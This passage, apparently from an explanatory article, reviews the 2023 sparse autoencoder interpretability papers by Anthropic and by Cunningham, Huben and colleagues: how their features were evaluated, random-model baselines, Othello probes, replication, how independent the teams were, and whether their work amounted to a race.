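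The loss here measures how badly the language model predicts text. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues thought such percentages were too high, because removing the layer may be an especially poor baseline. They found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages.

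Cunningham and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 mentioned earlier. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose from about 3.22 to 3.69, an increase of 0.47. We can't turn this into a percentage like Anthropic's without knowing the loss when the vector is removed. Even then the baselines would differ, since removing the residual stream discards far more than removing one MLP layer.

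Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four recent autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. They didn't test the 2023 design, but the result shows why neither team could rely on reconstruction alone.

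### Do the features come from the model or from its text?

An autoencoder might find patterns in the text itself instead of anything the model has learned. To test this, Anthropic shuffled the numbers within each of its model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same values. It then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The trained model's features did better in human scoring and in the token-prediction test, where their median was 74%, compared with 50% for the shuffled model's. But the shuffled model's features had the higher median automated activation score. A feature that always fires on "file" is easy to describe and predict, even though the model has learned nothing. Among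 features that weren't tied to one token, the trained model's scored higher.

The automated activation score was the main measure the two teams shared, so this result weakens the case for it. Anthropic reported the result in an appendix, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues later found the same problem in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), they trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They used a different automated score, which measures how well a model, given a description of a feature, can tell whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it.

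The trained and random models scored about the same in many settings, including with Pythia-410M, one of the two models Huben's team had used. The evidence is less clear for the other, Pythia-70M, because Heap and colleagues report lower scores for the random versions in their main text but similar scores in their captions. They also cite Anthropic's automated scores as separating trained from random one-layer models, which doesn't match the median activation scores in Anthropic's appendix.

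Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models that the scores missed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. The researchers concluded that the average scores were inadequate, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

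Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In their most successful version, each decoder direction started at a random value and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. On Gemma-2-2B, this restricted autoencoder scored close to an ordinary one on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

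The restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the decoder directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, but one feature from this autoencoder could still identify a concept such as sentiment about as well as one from an ordinary autoencoder. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

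### Finding features named in advance

In their 2023 papers, both teams started with the features their autoencoders had found and checked whether those features made sense. Huben later became more concerned with whether an autoencoder would find the features that matter. He tested this in early 2024 on a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Earlier research had shown that such models keep track of the board, and that a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one property from labelled examples, can read the board's state from their activations.

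Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's piece or the opponent's, which gives 192 properties. Huben's probes detected 180 of them well. He then trained an autoencoder of his team's 2023 design, with 1,024 features. Nine of the 180 properties had a feature that detected them well, and all nine were that a particular square was empty. When he used an earlier layer and untied the weights, as readers had suggested, the number rose to 33.

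His model was not very good at Othello, and about 5% of the moves it predicted were illegal, but other researchers who had used the original Othello model told him their results were extremely similar. A more serious objection was that the model may not represent each square separately. One of Huben's features was most active when five squares in a row were white. As in the earlier example of a feature that only occurs with a more general one, the sparsity penalty can favour one autoencoder unit for the combination over a separate unit for each square.

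*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders on the same kind of model. It finds that they capture features built from several parts more robustly than probes, which mainly detect whatever helps with classification. This supports the objection about units, but Huben's worry remains that someone looking for a particular property can't count on the autoencoder to have a feature for it.

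Huben returned to the problem in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, after Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. He took 22 safety-related features from the dictionary of 1 million features and compared descriptions to look for counterparts in the dictionary of 34 million. By his count, only 7 had one. Those without a counterpart included features for phishing attacks and for spying on people without their knowledge.

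Huben also objected to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. Anthropic had found a feature that, when very active, clearly indicated the Golden Gate Bridge. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, he estimated that this description fitted less than 10% of the feature's activations. This matters little for steering the model by holding the feature at a high value, but it is a serious problem for using features to detect things. A system that shut down whenever a "code error" feature was active would stop for many things that weren't errors, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

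### Usefulness in practice

By 2025, researchers were increasingly judging autoencoders by whether they performed tasks better than simpler tools. One test was sparse probing, in which researchers try to detect a known property from a few features. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of autoencoder features shrank when the competing probes made better use of the original activations. In other studies, classifiers built on autoencoder features did well, but only weaker methods were used for comparison. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after negative results on practical tasks.

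Steering results have been similarly disappointing. In a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from the average difference between activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, which may account for part of the gap.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend choosing a method to suit the task. They suggest that researchers who know what they want to detect start with a well-tuned probe, and that those who want to control a model's output also try directions taken straight from its activations. Autoencoders are more attractive when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, or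 when they want one set of features to reuse for many questions.

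## How independent the two projects were, and what their agreement shows

A finding is more convincing when two teams report it, especially if they worked independently. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben wrote that both teams had followed the 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He also believed that each team had been surprised to find the other doing similar work. Public exchanges between the two groups support his account of the common source, but make it unlikely that either team was still surprised when the papers came out.

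### From one report to two papers

Conjecture released the interim report on 13 December 2022, three months after Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published their work on superposition. Sharkey's team first tried sparse autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They chose 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about five of them in varying amounts. After training, they matched each true direction to the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity and averaged these similarities.

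The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions across an almost tenfold range of penalty coefficients and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well while learning the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too weak.

They then studied the MLP layers of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They had no true directions to compare against, so they looked for three signs that had identified good settings on the artificial data. In those earlier tests, dead neurons had appeared once the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, and the loss had levelled off around the right penalty. Dictionaries of different sizes had also agreed best when the smaller one was the right size, because dictionaries that find the true directions match each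 other, while those that miss them can differ in many ways.

None of these signs was clear in the language model. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead neurons, the loss had no obvious peak, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The team couldn't tell whether it had found the model's features. Sharkey later strongly suspected that the autoencoders hadn't trained long enough. In April 2023 his team posted a follow-up on a tiny model with 64 neurons per MLP layer, where the results looked more like those on artificial data. The team estimated that about 600 features were easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

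Anthropic's researchers were in contact with this work from the start. The interim report thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments. Its appendix also tests a method from Bricken's earlier research, adding noise to the autoencoder's input to get sparse features. This method also recovered the true directions, but within a narrower range of settings.

In a comment under the report, Tristan Hume wrote that he and his colleagues had been "working on very similar things at Anthropic recently". Hume was a lead author on the superposition paper and led an early version of Anthropic's dictionary-learning project before Tom Henighan took over. When Hume commented, early in the project, the group was already training autoencoders, but on synthetic data and on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It had not yet looked at dead neurons or compared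 dictionaries of different sizes. Sharkey replied that he was excited to see the results when they were ready.

Anthropic had therefore started using autoencoders before the report came out, and Sharkey, who later supervised the work of Huben's team, knew this long before either paper appeared. Other members of the team knew by June 2023. Cunningham and Riggs posted a replication of the experiment on artificial data, with public code because Conjecture's was proprietary. In the post they mentioned that Bricken had replicated the experiment at Anthropic.

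The teams also commented on each other's papers. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier versions of theirs. Bricken and colleagues thanked Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart, everyone on the other team except Sharkey. Both teams thanked the same three OpenAI researchers, who had helped develop the automated scoring that both papers used. Any surprise at the overlap probably came months before the teams published.

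Bricken and colleagues called the other project a "parallel investigation" motivated by Anthropic's superposition paper. They credited Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. (They also described the six-layer model in Sharkey's report as having one layer.) Their account partly answers Huben's question about inspiration. Anthropic already had the idea, but the report may have helped it choose among its options. "Parallel" describes the projects better than "independent" because, although the teams wrote their own code and studied their own models, they shared a starting point, a method and several advisers.

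### What kind of replication it was

Researchers use "replication" to mean several things. Repeating an experiment as closely as possible checks whether the original result was a mistake or a fluke. Applying the same method to a new model checks whether the result holds beyond the original model. Testing the same conclusion with a different method checks whether the conclusion depends on the method.

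The two papers of autumn 2023 applied the same method to different models, and mostly to different parts of them. Cunningham and Riggs had repeated an experiment that June, but neither team reran the other's study for these papers. A reviewer on LessWrong thought the earlier work was a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey objected that, given their timing and contents, neither the interim report nor the paper by Cunningham and colleagues was a reproduction. The reviewer agreed and admitted confusing the order of the papers.

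Anthropic's success on a second model still makes it unlikely that the features Huben's team found were a quirk of Pythia or of the residual stream. It also shows that the method can work with tied or untied weights and with very different amounts of training data.

The agreement is much weaker evidence about anything the teams had in common. Suppose a reader of the first paper thinks there is a 10% chance that a coding error produced the result, and another 10% chance that the loss and the automated score make features look clear whatever the model has learned. Anthropic wrote its own code, so its success should make the coding error seem much less likely. But if the loss and the score were at fault, Anthropic would have got a good result anyway, so the reader has little reason to lower the second 10%. Anthropic's blinded ratings and its test on a shuffled model are relevant to this second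 possibility, but they would be equally relevant if the other paper didn't exist.

Both teams' methods shared a flaw, shrinkage, and the teams' agreement did not expose it. Conmy had thought the penalty that causes shrinkage was exactly what sparse reconstruction needed, until he read Sharkey's later comments on the interim report.

Bricken and colleagues found some agreement across methods. Their features for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals resembled neurons that Anthropic had found earlier in models designed to have more readable neurons. Their features for French and for prime factors resembled ones that other researchers had found with probes. A fault peculiar to autoencoders wouldn't explain these matches. However, the matches involve only a handful of features, and Anthropic's researchers compared the features by description instead of measuring their similarity.

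### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda came closer to repeating Anthropic's experiment. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP layer of an open-source one-layer language model that used a smoother activation function (GELU) in place of ReLU. He wrote that the core results "seem to replicate" and that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. He also released two trained autoencoders, his training code and a tutorial so that others could check the features. Nanda belonged to neither team and set out to test a specific claim, though Anthropic had discussed its preliminary results with him and invited him to comment.

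Nanda also checked whether the features were just neurons. About 4% of the feature directions were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons, which surprised him.

In his replication, Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder vector, though their decoder vectors differed, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The shared direction appeared again when he trained with different random seeds, so he thought it was probably a real property of the model and not an artefact of the autoencoder. He couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced the autoencoder to avoid that direction, the rare features shared a different one.

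Bricken and colleagues had a similar group of very rare features but believed that it was an artefact of training. In February 2024, Anthropic's researchers traced nearly identical encoder vectors to an extra bias built from neurons that are weakly active on all text. This could reconcile the two views. If Nanda's direction had the same cause, it didn't represent anything in the text and so wasn't a feature, but it recurred with every seed because the model's neurons stayed the same.

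### Whether the same features come back

Anthropic tested reproducibility mainly by comparing its two copies of the language model, which differed only in their random seeds. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on each copy and ran both on the same text. They matched each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way.

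A correlation of 0.72 means one feature's activations account for about half of the variation in the other's (0.72² ≈ 0.52). For neurons, the share is about a fifth. The comparison slightly favours the features, because each could be matched with thousands of candidates while each neuron had only 512. It is also an easy test, since the two models had the same design and training data. Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

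Features that fire on the same text don't always have the same effects. The Arabic features in the two models had an activation correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their direct effects on each possible next token was only 0.23. Both made Arabic tokens more likely, while their many small effects on other tokens looked like noise. In the most extreme case, two features fired on "pone", which stands for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both predicted the full stop that follows "pone", the only token they both affected strongly. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that actually came next, features with similar activations usually helped with the same predictions.

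The match might also come from the text. A feature that fires whenever the word "file" appears will correlate almost perfectly with a "file" feature from any other model run on the same passages, and Anthropic's shuffled model had features like that. The method gives stable results across seeds, but some of that stability may not depend on what the models learned.

The figure of 0.72 also does not measure how much depends on the autoencoder, because Anthropic changed the language model and the autoencoder together. Separating their effects would require training several autoencoders on activations from a single model. Conjecture's interim report did this with dictionaries of different sizes, and many of their features did not match, although this may be because the training was short.

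Some mismatch is likely even if both dictionaries are good. Bricken and colleagues found that features divide as the dictionary grows, which they called feature splitting. With 512 features, their autoencoder had one feature for all base64 text. With 4,096 it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 it had many more. Two autoencoders could therefore match poorly because they divide base64 differently, even if both describe it correctly.

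Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features, but thought the matches across seeds suggested that features "have some existence beyond individual models". They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would reveal an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Cunningham and colleagues doubted that there is a single correct decomposition, but thought confirming this would take many more experiments. The teams' agreement that the method finds interpretable directions doesn't settle whether another method would find the same ones.

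### Sharkey's case for publishing early

After both papers came out, Sharkey estimated that the interim report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He thought the two papers partly vindicated Conjecture's earlier policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which he believed had been unduly criticized.

The case is strong that the report helped Huben's team, which wrote that the report had motivated its work and published nine months after it. The benefit to Anthropic is much harder to estimate, since Hume's group was already training autoencoders. The report's published tests may have saved the group some time, or helped Bricken when he argued for autoencoders within the company. A low estimate for Anthropic and a higher one for Huben's team would both fit within Sharkey's range.

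Publishing early also had drawbacks. The report gave very tentative evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey felt that many people read too much into the number despite the caveats, and he regretted including it.

He also regretted dividing the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary size then halves the penalty on each active feature, so researchers have to double the coefficient to compensate. The report had presented the need for larger coefficients in larger dictionaries as a complication of the method, but much of that need probably came from this choice. Sharkey recalled that Riggs spotted the problem while working on the later paper. This is one point in favor of Sharkey's policy, since it let someone else see the mistake and correct it.

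Sharkey also predicted that sparse autoencoders would remain a central method for the foreseeable future, which he admitted was "not very foreseeable". Despite later doubts about their usefulness, Anthropic's interpretability team still called them a valuable tool in a June 2026 note.

### Multiple discovery and the idea of a race

A commenter on Huben's post saw the two papers as a case of multiple discovery, where several people find the same thing at about the same time. To the commenter, this suggested that many teams were racing for easy results and that no single team was critical, so slowing research down would require stopping all of them.

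The teams were less independent than the argument requires. If two groups reach a result separately, removing one hardly delays it, and these papers came out less than three weeks apart. But both projects grew out of Anthropic's superposition paper. Without it, both might have started much later, which would make Anthropic's team critical. The commenter's lesson is also in tension with Sharkey's, because the more certain it is that Anthropic would have reached the result anyway, the less the interim report can have sped it up.

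Older work is better evidence that many people could have had the idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that applied dictionary learning to a transformer's residual stream, and researchers had used sparse autoencoders on word embeddings before that. The experiments also needed so little compute that a small group without a company behind it could run them. One of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

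The two teams read each other's drafts, so "race" describes them poorly. Cheap interpretability experiments also provide little evidence about how hard it would be to slow the development of the largest AI models, which takes far more money and computing power. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) offers more direct evidence for the commenter's conclusion about those models. It describes AI executives and researchers who increasingly doubt that they can safely slow down alone, and who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on everyone.
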